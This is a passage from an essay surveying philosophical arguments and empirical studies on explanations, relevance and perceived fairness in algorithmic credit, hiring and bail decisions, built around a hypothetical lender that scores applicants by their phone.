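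Vredenburgh also wants people to learn what generally causes the outcome the rule is meant to promote. For borrowers, this would probably include keeping debts low and building savings, but it wouldn't include buying an $800 phone. The applicant could follow this advice and fail again because of her phone. The explanation is useful to her only if the score mostly rewards what causes repayment, so Vredenburgh's argument gives some indirect support for using factors that borrowers can recognize.

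The right is still only a right to be told the reasons. Vredenburgh distinguishes it from public justification, which would require reasons that all citizens should find adequate. The lender could comply by explaining that it takes phones into account because they indicate wealth. The applicant could then challenge that reason, but the right doesn't guarantee that she could accept it.

Tae Wan Kim and Bryan Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2022), base the right to an explanation on trust. When people agree to let a company use their data, neither side can foresee everything the company will do with it. Their consent is more like trusting someone with an open-ended task than completing a sale, so the company owes them an account of what it did. The applicant may have given her email address so that the lender could write to her, and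 the lender used it to judge her. She could ask about this even if the lender were small and had many competitors. But if the lender had announced beforehand that it scored email addresses, her complaint about trust would be much weaker, though she could still object just as strongly that her address was irrelevant to the decision.

### Is an explanation the best remedy?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases there is no such right. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a general explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what people want. If the lender has confused the applicant with somebody else, for example, she needs the lender to correct the file. If the score discriminates, an auditor who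 examines 10,000 decisions can detect it far more reliably than an applicant can from her own letter. They also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science. A government that uses a traffic model to set speed limits doesn't owe each driver an explanation of the model.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a general right. How rare they are depends partly on what makes a decision unjustified. If only inaccuracy and discrimination count, audits will catch most of the problems. But if it is also wrong to refuse people on grounds they couldn't accept, the phone score could pass an audit for accuracy and discrimination, and the applicant would never learn that she had a complaint. Someone who accepts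 the recognition requirement therefore has more use for explanations than Karlan and Kugelberg allow, although an auditor could also publish a list of the factors used.

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) criticize the argument from self-advocacy. An explanation helps people stand up for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. In some decisions, nobody can state the criteria in advance, because finding out what matters is part of the job. A publisher choosing first novels may be very good at it but unable to explain how. If she could use only criteria that a rejected author could verify, she would probably choose worse books. Cordasco and Véliz see a similar trade-off in AI systems and conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right to detailed explanations, though legality, fairness or trust may sometimes require one.

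Lending seems to fall in between. The lender knows it wants repayment but has to discover which facts predict it. A rule that relied only on checkable and familiar facts would lose some accuracy. At about $50 per loan, that loss might be acceptable, whereas a publisher under the same rule might lose most of what makes her good at her work.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) defends a different compromise, in which people can use opaque AI even for high-risk decisions as long as they can still explain those decisions. This rules out systems that do nearly all the deciding and leave a person to check the output. A loan officer could use AI to find missing documents or unusual debts, and then decide for reasons she could give the applicant.

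### A right to a better machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Huq (2020) asks whether people should have a right to have a human decide about them. Huq considers four possible grounds for this right: machines might make more mistakes overall, deny people the chance to take part and hear reasons, make decisions that are badly reasoned or ignore the individual, or do wider damage, for instance by shifting power in society. Huq finds that none of the four justifies a general right. The paper mentions the case of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city let people choose the pipes again, and they found defective ones far less often.

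Catherine Taylor's experience may not support such a right, because the best remedy for a bad automated system may be a better one. She also failed an automated check when she applied for federal housing assistance, and it took a conscientious person to discover the mistake. But a hurried official might have missed it, and a system that compared Social Security numbers could have prevented it.

Huq does say that the state shouldn't use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where the decision calls for a moral judgment. Elsewhere, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would also cover due process, privacy and equality.

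A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that about 12 of every 100 people given a 12 percent risk of default do default. Calibration is a reasonable demand to make of a lender, but it can't settle the dispute about the phone. A score that counts the phone and email address puts the applicant's risk at 12 percent and one that ignores them puts it at 6 percent, yet both could be perfectly calibrated. The first separates good risks from bad ones better, but calibration alone gives neither the applicant a reason to object to it nor the lender a reason to insist on it.

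### Do companies owe people this too?

Huq limits the argument to the state, and Rawls was concerned with constitutions. A lender can't imprison anyone or make people apply for its loans, so moral demands on governments may not apply to companies.

Some of the arguments don't depend on the state. Scanlon's test covers what individuals do to each other, and Daniels and Sabin developed their conditions for health plans that were often private businesses. Vredenburgh includes private institutions if they distribute things people need as a matter of justice. In a country where poorer people need credit to get an education, they can't easily stay out of the credit market, even though nobody forces them to borrow.

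If this is right, what a company owes people depends on how badly they need what it offers and, as in Creel and Hellman's argument about shared scores, on whether they can get it elsewhere. A furniture shop that won't let a customer pay for a sofa two weeks later owes her much less justification than a country's main mortgage banks would if they refused her a loan. Vredenburgh suggests that if the government made banks use several different scoring models, personalized explanations of any one model would matter less.

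### Why she doesn't get a veto

Hardly any of these arguments would let the applicant exclude a factor just because she thinks it is irrelevant, since other people have claims too. If she can veto the phone as a factor, the man with the short credit history can veto a score that ignores it, and someone who has missed six payments can veto the use of repayment records. A lender that needed everyone's agreement couldn't score anyone. To decide whose objections count, we need a standard for which objections are reasonable, and we then no longer require actual agreement. Even Forst's veto works only against reasons that fail his two conditions.

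Rubel and colleagues argue that explicit consent can't be what makes a government legitimate, because most people have never agreed to be governed. They cite John Christman's suggestion that political principles are legitimate only if reasonable citizens "would not be understandably alienated from them". This test gives more weight to the applicant's own values than most of the others do. If her character were scored by the way she types, she might feel alienated from the score even if she couldn't fault the statistics. But she would still have to feel that way after reflection, and her reaction would have to make sense to others, so merely disliking the score wouldn't be enough.

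The affected person's opinion can still be valuable as evidence, because people often know their own interests better than decision-makers do. When a US agency proposes a rule, it publishes the rule with its reasons and invites comments. Vredenburgh uses this procedure to show why people can't have any real influence without being given reasons. A lender could do something similar before adding a factor. Suppose it proposed to count the time of day when people shop online, on the theory that late-night shopping shows a lack of self-control. A nurse could point out that she shops at 3 a.m. because she works nights. The lender wouldn't have to drop the factor just because she disliked it, but it would owe her an answer.

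## Do people accept decisions more readily when the grounds seem relevant?

The invented lender has a practical reason to care what applicants think of its factors, because people who consider a refusal fair may complain less and come back later. Psychologists have studied such reactions since the 1970s, mostly under the name *procedural justice*, which means the fairness of how someone reaches a decision rather than of its outcome. If relevant grounds make refusals easier to accept, a defender of the recognition requirement might argue that such grounds also make decisions more legitimate. That argument works only if acceptance is a sign of legitimacy, which is doubtful.

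One experiment suggests that people care about more than accuracy. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices, each between two hypothetical hiring systems. They randomly varied the systems' features to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would pick a system.

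| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being picked (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A person decides after the AI makes suggestions, instead of the AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Rejected applicants can have a person review the decision | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
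| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

The job seekers valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. If they had wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues think people may value an appeal partly because it shows respect, but some respondents may have doubted that appeals would work in a system with so many errors.

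The experiment didn't vary the grounds of the decision. Respondents learned that a system offered a "meaningful explanation", but not whether it based its decisions on their work experience or their phone. They also read only that "AI" would decide, so they could have pictured anything from a points table to a language model.

### Being heard

In the early 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker staged trials in a laboratory. Students played rival companies in a business game, and the experimenters accused one side of spying on the other. In some trials each side had its own lawyer, while in others a single investigator presented the facts for both. The experimenters had fixed the verdicts in advance. Students found the trials with their own lawyers fairer and more satisfying, even when they lost.

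Thibaut and Walker thought people want to control what the judge hears because this gives them a better chance of winning, but Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley showed in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990) that this can't be the only reason. Their students had to meet a work target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some not at all. The first group thought the procedure was fairest, but the students who spoke too late still thought it was fairer than those who never spoke. *How voice shapes reactions to impartial decision makers* (2013) reports an economic experiment in which people who had been able to state their opinion were kinder to the authority afterwards, whatever it had decided.

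The psychologist Tom Tyler looked for similar effects outside the laboratory. In 1984 his team interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone, and a year later interviewed 804 of them again. Among people who had dealt with the police or the courts, fair treatment affected their view of the authorities more than getting the result they wanted. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, summarize his finding that even people who came out worse off were willing to comply with the law if the process was fair. But Tyler didn't assign fair or unfair treatment at random, so people who already trusted the police may have remembered the same treatment as fairer. The second interviews let him account for people's earlier opinions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

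These studies are about having a say and being treated well, and relevant grounds hardly come into them. They are also missing, at least by name, from the best-known list of what makes a procedure fair. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal published its six rules in 1980, and *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) applies them to algorithms:

- Consistency: the decision-maker treats everyone the same way.
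- Accuracy: the decision rests on good information.
- Bias suppression: prejudice and self-interest play no part.
- Representativeness: the procedure reflects the concerns of the people it affects.
- Correctability: someone can change a bad decision.
- Ethicality: the procedure fits people's moral standards.

The lender's score is consistent, and an appeals process would make it correctable. Using the phone improves the score's forecasts, so its use could fail only on ethicality, and the applicant and the lender already disagree about whether using it is ethical.

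### Tests that look like the job

Research on job applicants tests relevance more directly. In 1993 the psychologist Stephen Gilliland proposed ten rules for fair hiring, including honesty, useful feedback, a chance for applicants to show what they can do, and job-relatedness. *Applicant Reactions to Hiring Procedures* (Truxillo, Bauer and Garcia, 2017) defines job-relatedness as the extent to which people think a test measures aspects of the job. A typing test, for example, is job-related for a typist.

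*Applicant Reactions to Selection Procedures* (Hausknecht, Day and Thomas, 2004) combined results from 86 samples. It split job-relatedness into face validity, which is whether a test looks like the job, and perceived predictive validity, which is whether applicants believe the test forecasts how well they would do the job. Applicants' reactions had a correlation of 0.50 with face validity and 0.54 with perceived predictive validity, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These are strong relationships for this kind of research. By comparison, the correlations for age, sex and ethnic background were between −0.03 and 0.05.

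To the hypothetical applicant, her phone has neither kind of validity. The lender could give it the second kind by showing her how often people with such phones default, but choosing a phone would still look nothing like repaying a loan. The two correlations are almost equal, so we can't tell from them whether the default figures would satisfy her. The ranking of hiring methods suggests they might not, since handwriting analysis, an older way of judging character from small habits, came last.

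Correlations also can't show that relevance causes people to react well. Someone who likes an employer may rate its tests highly on everything. About half the samples were people, mainly college students, responding to imagined situations. Bauer, Dolen and colleagues (1998) avoided some of these problems by following 144 real applicants for an accounting job from before the test until after they got their results. Several of the study's five measures of fair procedure still predicted what applicants thought of the organization when their earlier opinions were controlled for, but job-relatedness was only one of the five.

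People may also accept a test for reasons other than its resemblance to the job. In *Applicant Reactions to Alternative Selection Procedures* (1993), applicants' reactions depended on whether they trusted the employer to interpret the results and thought the employer needed the test. Their reactions also depended on how well they expected to do, which suggests that some applicants judged the test by whether it would help them.

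### After the rejection

The best comparison of relevance with other factors comes from a study of applicants to a US government agency. In *So You Didn't Get the Job . . . Now What Do You Think?*, Schleicher, Venkataramani and colleagues (2006) surveyed 754 applicants who had spent a day doing interviews, a group discussion and a writing exercise. Before hearing the result, the applicants rated the assessments' fairness and relevance to the job, how well they had been able to show their abilities, how well the agency had communicated, and how it had treated them. Fairness had a correlation of 0.69 with relevance, 0.68 with opportunity to perform, 0.62 with communication and 0.59 with treatment.

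About three months after the decision, 249 applicants, including 100 the agency had rejected, answered the questions again. The weights below show how strongly each rating was associated with overall fairness when the other three were held constant.

| Rating | Everyone, before the result | Rejected | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity to perform | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Relevance to the job | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
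| Treatment | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Communication | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Among the rejected applicants, the weight of relevance fell to zero. Schleicher and colleagues attribute this to people's wish to think well of themselves. If you admit that you did badly on a test, calling it irrelevant helps only a little, because you still lack whatever it measures, whereas if you never had a proper chance to show your ability, you can go on believing that you have it. In rejected applicants' written comments, an average of 36 percent of the points were about opportunity to perform and 4 percent were about relevance.

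The zero exaggerates the change. People who thought the assessments were relevant mostly also thought they had been able to show their abilities, so the two ratings overlap, and the calculation counts the overlap toward only one of them. When Schleicher and colleagues used a method that divides the overlap, relevance kept some importance for the rejected applicants, although it still came last. The rejected applicants who answered the second survey may also be unusual. Normally only about a fifth of applicants at this stage get an offer, which would mean that the agency turned down about 600 of the 754 and that most of those people didn't answer the survey.

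The loan applicant might complain that her phone is irrelevant, or that the lender gave her no chance to show that she is reliable. The two complaints are closely connected, because she can show reliability through her repayment record but not through her phone. A factor that applicants recognize as relevant could therefore seem fair partly because they have a chance to do well on it.

The outcome also affects what people think of the procedure. On a five-point scale, the rejected applicants rated the fairness of the assessments at 3.47, and the selected ones rated it at 4.33. Truxillo, Bauer and Garcia call the outcome perhaps the most consistent determinant of how applicants react. In an online experiment, people also rated an algorithm as fairer when it predicted in their favor, and this effect was larger than that of telling them the algorithm was very biased against particular groups.

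The procedure still matters when the outcome is unfavorable. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework for explaining reactions to decisions*, report that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result seems fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on the procedure. The invented applicant might be just as upset about a refusal based on her debts, but think better of the lender.

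Refused applicants have a motive to find fault. Applicants who are still waiting for the result don't know whether the assessment will help or hurt them, so they are a better guide to what people could reasonably accept. In Schleicher and colleagues' survey, relevance mattered a great deal before applicants heard the result.

### When an algorithm decides

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports that people considered a personnel decision less fair if an algorithm had made it than if a human had made the same decision. The paper draws on four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a larger experiment with 1,654 people in an organization. Participants thought the algorithm would turn qualities such as personality and potential into numbers and ignore the circumstances, so they assumed it used worse information. The paper also gives an example from Google,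 where engineers rejected managers' proposal to use algorithms for hiring and promotion decisions, even though the managers could show that the algorithms were as accurate as people and more efficient.

This complaint is about what a decision leaves out, like that of the sports car driver who wanted the insurer to consider his skill. A lender could partly meet it by collecting more data. Dropping the phone from the score wouldn't help, because the three remaining numbers would reduce a person to numbers just as much.

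Other experiments suggest that people also judge a decision's fairness by whether a human helps make it. In four online studies, Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues (2023), in *Applicants' fairness perceptions of algorithm-driven hiring procedures*, asked people to imagine that they were applying for a job. Participants rated hiring by an algorithm alone as less fair than hiring by a person, whether or not an algorithm assisted that person. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, participants rated a machine's prediction with a lot of human involvement as the fairest arrangement, ahead of a human deciding freely. People's beliefs about which arrangement was more accurate explain part of the difference, so a person who prefers a human judge may just want fewer mistakes.

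Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, found that people who read about automated decisions worried about arbitrariness, generalization and indignity, much as the philosophers do. But in the study's three experiments, the style of the explanation mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. A loan applicant normally gets a single letter, so she has no other explanation to compare it with. Binns and colleagues suggest there may be no best way to explain an algorithm's decision.

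Martin and Waldman ran the closest test of the recognition requirement. In nine surveys, they showed people short descriptions of companies' automated decisions and varied the decision's importance, its outcome, the data used and the safeguards offered. Good outcomes made decisions seem more legitimate. Notices and impact statements generally didn't, but an appeals process helped when the outcome was bad. If the company had used an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as the day of the week or race, good outcomes and appeals lost most of their benefit and couldn't make up for the use of that factor.

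So people do seem to care about the grounds of a decision, not only about winning or having someone to complain to. But race is objectionable because using it discriminates, so the day of the week is the better comparison for the phone. People presumably assumed that the day of the week predicts nothing, whereas phones did predict something among the German furniture shop's customers. A fairer test for the lender would compare two factors that predict equally well, one familiar and one odd, and tell people that they do. Without that, we can't separate a dislike of irrelevant factors from a dislike of inaccurate ones.

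People can care about which information a system uses even when it isn't deciding whether to approve or refuse a loan. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), participants from Kiva, a nonprofit lending website, discussed which information should affect the order in which the site displays loans. Their views on this strongly affected how fair they thought the system was.

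### Explanations that explain nothing

If acceptance depends on whether the grounds *seem* relevant, the lender may be able to increase it by explaining the grounds, without changing them. *To justify or excuse?* (2003), a meta-analysis of 54 samples, found that explanations strongly affected whether people thought a decision was fair and how they responded to it. *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 samples with a total of 3,481 people and found that explanations made hiring tests seem fairer. The effect was larger in real hiring, and larger for personality tests than for tests of cognitive ability. This may be because it is often harder to see what a personality test has to do with the job. If so, explanations might also help when the lender's grounds involve phones.

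Part of the effect may have little to do with the reasons. In *Using Pre-Test Explanations to Improve Test-Taker Reactions*, McCarthy, Bauer and colleagues (2017) found that explanations before a test affected how respected and reassured 269 working adults felt. Explanations also narrow the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions, according to research reviewed in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025).

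The content of the explanations is another reason for doubt. Researchers distinguish a justification, which gives a reason why the decision was right, from an excuse, which says the decision-maker had no choice. "People with your kind of phone default more often" is a justification. "We had money for only 700 loans this year" is an excuse. Truxillo, Bauer and Garcia report that excuses tend to work better, though the meta-analysis of job applicants found no difference. An applicant who calms down after hearing the excuse hasn't accepted the phone as relevant, because the lender hasn't mentioned it.

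An explanation may make people more likely to agree to a request even when it contains no information. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone approach 120 people at a photocopier and ask to go first. When the favor was small, 60 percent agreed to a plain request, 94 percent agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93 percent agreed if the person said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. When the favor was large, 24 percent agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42 percent agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush.

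For a similar experiment in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food, with a real explanation, an empty one or none. People who got the empty explanation reported about as much trust as those who got the real one, but with about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. The photocopier results also suggest that people pay more attention to reasons when more is at stake. A loan matters much more than a meal or a place at a photocopier, so an applicant might notice an empty explanation.

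Real information about how a decision was made sometimes fails to persuade people that it is fair. In a laboratory study, groups divided goods with an algorithm's help. Explaining the algorithm's standards did not by itself make the division seem fairer, and showing people how the algorithm had reached the outcome had mixed effects. Letting them change the division consistently made it seem fairer.

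### Accepting a refusal and having reason to

Suppose the invented lender refuses 1,000 people and tries two letters. When the letter gives the phone and email address as the grounds, 80 people complain. When it says that the lender "carefully considered all aspects of your application", 30 complain. The lender has refused the same people for the same reasons, so if fewer complaints meant more legitimacy, the lender could become more legitimate by telling people less. AI makes such letters easier to write, and they needn't be vague. A language model like the one that refused a loan application with bad grammar and cited the credit score can give a reason that looks relevant whether or not it is the true one.

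Some researchers define legitimacy as a quality that leads people "to feel obligated to obey" an authority's decisions voluntarily, a view Martin and Waldman quote from Tyler. On that definition, a misleading letter produces real legitimacy if it makes people feel obligated to obey, which makes the letter hard to criticize. The definition is useful for predicting who will obey a court order, but it covers only perceived legitimacy. Martin and Waldman measure perceptions and deny that adopting any particular safeguard would make automated decisions legitimate in a democratic society.

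People's behavior is an even weaker guide to acceptance than what they say. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt asked their job seekers whether AI hiring is legitimate and whether they would apply to employers that use it. On a five-point scale, the average was 2.85 for legitimacy and 3.24 for applying. About 8 percent doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. People who need a job or a loan can't always avoid procedures they object to, so a lender can't conclude from having plenty of applicants that they approve of its score. Seeing a procedure as fairer doesn't necessarily change behavior either. Truxillo, Bauer and Garcia describe a study in which an explanation made a test seem fairer to police candidates but had no effect on how many later dropped out of training.

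Acceptance is better evidence when people know which factors the lender uses and how well those factors predict default, but don't yet know whether they will gain or lose. The lender could show new applicants its four factors and the default figures, then ask whether each factor should count before scoring anyone. If most applicants accepted the phone as a factor, it would be hard to argue that nobody could reasonably see it as relevant. They could still be wrong about whether it is a proper ground for refusing a loan, just as a woman can be wrong to accept her sex as one.

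## Which factors do people think a decision may rest on, and do they agree?

Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, asked 1,095 American adults almost the same question that the invented lender might ask new applicants. They read about a lender that wanted to predict who would fail to repay on time, so it could charge them more or refuse them, and about a car insurer that wanted to predict claims. For each company, they rated 16 kinds of information from 1 (very unfair to use) to 5 (very fair). Kiviat told them that, according to the company's statistical analysis, every item helped predict the outcome.

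| Information | Lending | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Paying rent on time | 3.97 | not asked |
| Credit report or score | 3.82 | 2.76 |
| Income | 3.58 | 2.37 |
| Number of addresses in the past five years | 2.89 | 2.45 |
| Speeding tickets | 2.75 | 3.98 |
| Social media activity | 1.99 | 1.80 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.97 | 1.70 |
| Sex | 1.94 | 2.03 |
| Websites visited | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Race or ethnicity | 1.86 | 1.77 |

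Unlike the people who objected to using the day of the week in Martin and Waldman's surveys, Kiviat's respondents had a reason to think the factors were predictive, but they still thought using the websites someone visits was about as unfair as using race. The test is imperfect because Kiviat didn't say how well each factor predicts, and some respondents refused to believe the company.

People also judged the same fact differently depending on its use. Seventy-five percent thought it was fair for car insurers to consider speeding tickets, but only 33 percent thought it was fair for lenders to do so. For credit scores, the figures were 36 percent for insurers and 68 percent for lenders.

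Whether people had chosen the behavior didn't predict the ratings well. Grocery shopping and browsing are choices, but they were rated lowest, along with race and sex. Half the respondents thought it was fair for an insurer to use a tracking device to see how hard someone brakes, but only about 30 percent thought it was fair to track when or where they drive.

Kiviat's list didn't include phones. The closest items are probably websites and groceries, which suggests that most people would reject the use of phone brand. But browsing history is much more private than a phone's brand, and Kiviat asked for written reasons only about other items, so we can't tell whether people rejected browsing history as irrelevant or as intrusive.

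### Links that make sense to people

In those written answers, people who called a factor fair mostly said it was related to what the company wanted to predict. A few cited the statistics they had just read about, but many more came up with their own explanation for the link. Kiviat found two common explanations. One was that a person behaves the same way in similar situations, so someone who pays the television bill late will probably repay a loan late. The other was that behavior reveals character. For example, one respondent thought people who are responsible with credit are likely to be responsible drivers.

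The first kind of link doesn't help the lender. The lender would have to explain it through character, for instance by saying that people who buy a good phone outright are good at saving. But a cheap phone could also be a sign of thrift.

This resembles the most common complaint among respondents who called a factor unfair, which was that it lumps together people who differ morally. Frequent moves can result from evictions, but also from promotions or military transfers. One respondent wrote of driving at night, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." Respondents rarely made this complaint about hard braking, although some drivers brake hard to avoid a child. Kiviat concludes that people don't generally mind being judged as part of a group, as long as it is the right group. A few respondents did object to averages as such, including one who had moved a lot when young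 and never failed to repay a loan.

The applicant could make the same complaint about her phone, because people with her kind of phone and a free email address include some who are broke, some who are careful with money, and some who don't care about phones. Late payments also have different causes, such as carelessness or illness, and respondents mentioned freezing winters that make heating bills unaffordable. They still gave utility bills an average rating of 3.78 as a factor in lending. So they seem to tolerate a factor that groups together people in different situations if its link to lending is obvious enough.

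### What people disagree about

Americans largely agreed about the items at the top and bottom of Kiviat's list, but not about those in the middle. Thirty-six percent said it was fair for a lender to use past addresses, and 37 percent said it was unfair. Some of the disagreement was between people with strong opinions. Twenty percent thought it was very fair for an insurer to track how someone drives, and 19 percent thought it was very unfair.

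Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) studied the sources of such disagreements in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They asked 576 Americans about ten kinds of information that the COMPAS risk score uses, in a scenario where judges decide who gets bail. The table below shows the answers of the 196 respondents who came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In each row, the remaining respondents answered "neutral".

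| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighborhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
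| Education and behavior at school | 21% | 71% |

The other 380 respondents, whom a survey firm had recruited to resemble the US population, ranked the items similarly but agreed with each other less.

Respondents also rated each item on eight properties. Four were whether it was relevant to the decision, whether someone could assess it reliably, whether it was private, and whether a person could choose to change it. The other four were whether it could cause a defendant to breach bail, whether using it could create a vicious cycle, whether using it could harm groups that the law protects, and whether it could result from belonging to such a group. Using only these ratings, a simple statistical model predicted whether a respondent would call an item fair with 88 percent accuracy for the Mechanical Turk group and 87 percent for the others.

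Relevance had by far the strongest effect. Each extra point for relevance, on a seven-point scale, multiplied the odds that a respondent would call the item fair by 2.47. If someone had a 30 percent chance of calling it fair, one more point would raise that to about 51 percent. The next strongest properties were causing the outcome, which multiplied the odds by 1.29, reliability (1.27) and choice (1.18). The two properties about protected groups had no clear effect, but neither race nor sex was among the ten items, so this doesn't show that people are indifferent to discrimination.

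People seem to care about relevance more than anything else, but this supports the recognition requirement less than it first appears to, because the statement respondents rated, that the information "is relevant for making this decision", is ambiguous. It could mean that the information helps to predict who will breach bail (statistical relevance) or that it is a proper thing for a judge to consider (moral relevance). Respondents who read it the second way were more or less rating fairness again.

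Because the same model worked for most respondents, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people weigh the properties in much the same way and disagree mainly about which factors have them, especially about what causes what. If so, people who disagree about a factor might come to agree once they have better evidence, as supporters of the "could reasonably agree" version of the requirement hope.

Kiviat's results are less encouraging. Respondents were told that the number of past addresses predicts late repayment, and they still split almost evenly. The two findings are compatible if people accept the correlation but disagree about the reason for it. Someone who thinks frequent movers were evicted and someone who thinks they were promoted can look at the same repayment figures without changing their minds. To settle the matter, the lender would have to find out why frequent movers repay late,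 which is much harder than establishing the correlation.

The strictest version of the requirement, which lets each applicant decide what is relevant, looks unworkable given this much disagreement. Only about three-quarters of Kiviat's respondents thought lenders could fairly use rent payments, the most popular factor on the list. A lender that used only factors most people accept would still refuse some applicants on grounds they reject. The moderate version doesn't depend on how many people accept a factor, and a survey can't show which objections are reasonable.

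### Odd and even house numbers

Most research of this kind is American. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of 39 studies, lists 23 from the United States and one each from South Korea and China.

The closest parallel to the phone comes from a Dutch survey of 999 people, reported in *Discrimination and AI in Insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked whether a car insurer could base its prices on factors such as the driver's age, the car's color, and whether the driver's house number is odd or even. Respondents rated the house number as the least logical factor, and they rated having a letter in the house number, such as 4A, only slightly higher. On average, they considered only two of the practices fair: tracking how someone drives and considering the car's maximum speed.

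People who found the practices more logical also thought they were fairer, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation between fairness and being able to influence the price was 0.73. A correlation of 0.92 is suspiciously high for a survey. The calculation seems to use each person's average across all the practices, so people who trust insurers may have given high marks for everything. The statement "I find it logical that the insurer determines the premium like this" is also similar to "I think this practice is fair".

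Respondents mostly agreed that the illogical practices were unfair, but they were divided about the more logical ones. So people may rarely accept a factor unless they see its logic, though seeing it isn't always enough. For example, plenty of Americans have heard that men drive more dangerously than women, but Kiviat's respondents still rated the use of sex in car insurance only 2.03.

People would probably think it fairer to use the phone than an odd house number, because it's easier to think of a reason the phone might matter and a phone is easier to change. But they might not think it much fairer. People can walk more, yet the Dutch respondents thought it was unfair for a life insurer to give discounts to customers whose step counters showed 10,000 steps a day, and they didn't think customers had much influence over a price set that way.

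### Can an explanation change people's minds?

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues doubt that insurers could convince customers that odd factors are relevant, but they didn't test this. There is evidence that explanations can change opinions about a factor, even race.

Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, asked a representative sample of 1,009 Americans to choose between two tools for assessing defendants before trial, one that used race and one that didn't. Other participants chose between a tool that used gender and one that didn't. Among participants who got no further information, 90 percent preferred the tool that didn't use race, and 65 percent preferred the one that didn't use gender.

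Another group first read a short passage in which experts argued for including race. The experts said that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go, so three past arrests are weaker evidence of risk for a Black man than for a white man. They argued that a tool that ignores race would therefore overestimate the danger from Black defendants. People who read this passage averaged close to zero on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the tool that ignores race) to 3 (strongly prefer the tool that includes it). A passage about women's lower rate of violent crime had a similar but smaller effect. In separate surveys, 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers reacted to the passages in much the same way as the public.

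For race, the explanation increased support more than numbers did. Some participants saw only figures for how many defendants each tool would release. They supported the tool that considered race less than people who had read the explanation did, even when it released 70 percent of Black defendants and the other tool released 50 percent. Nyarko and colleagues suspect that the explanation's examples were easier to relate to.

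This is the best evidence here that people can learn to see a factor as relevant. But the passage explained why race changes the meaning of an arrest, said that ignoring race hurts Black defendants, and attributed both points to experts, and any of these could have changed people's minds. Only about 60 people read each passage. An average near zero also means that they were divided or unsure, not that they approved.

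Mentioning accuracy can also change people's answers. Nyarko and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 100 people, 21 percent of whom thought it was fair to use race in such a tool. When asked next whether it would be fair if it made the predictions more accurate, 42 percent said yes. For gender, the share rose from 26 to 55 percent. People may have taken the second question as a hint to reconsider, though, and many still kept their original answer.

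The hypothetical lender could write its own passage explaining that using the phone as a factor helps reliable borrowers with short credit histories get loans. Kiviat's survey doesn't show whether people find an odd factor fairer if it gives more of them access to credit. If applicants' approval of using the phone rose after they read the passage, the lender might conclude that they now recognized the phone as relevant.

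The lender should be careful, because people can find a convincing story for almost any pattern, as Selbst and Barocas discovered with the wolves and huskies. It could check by giving some applicants a true explanation and others an equally plausible made-up one. If both raised applicants' approval by the same amount, this would show that the lender can persuade people, but not that they can tell when a phone is relevant.

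### What people would give up

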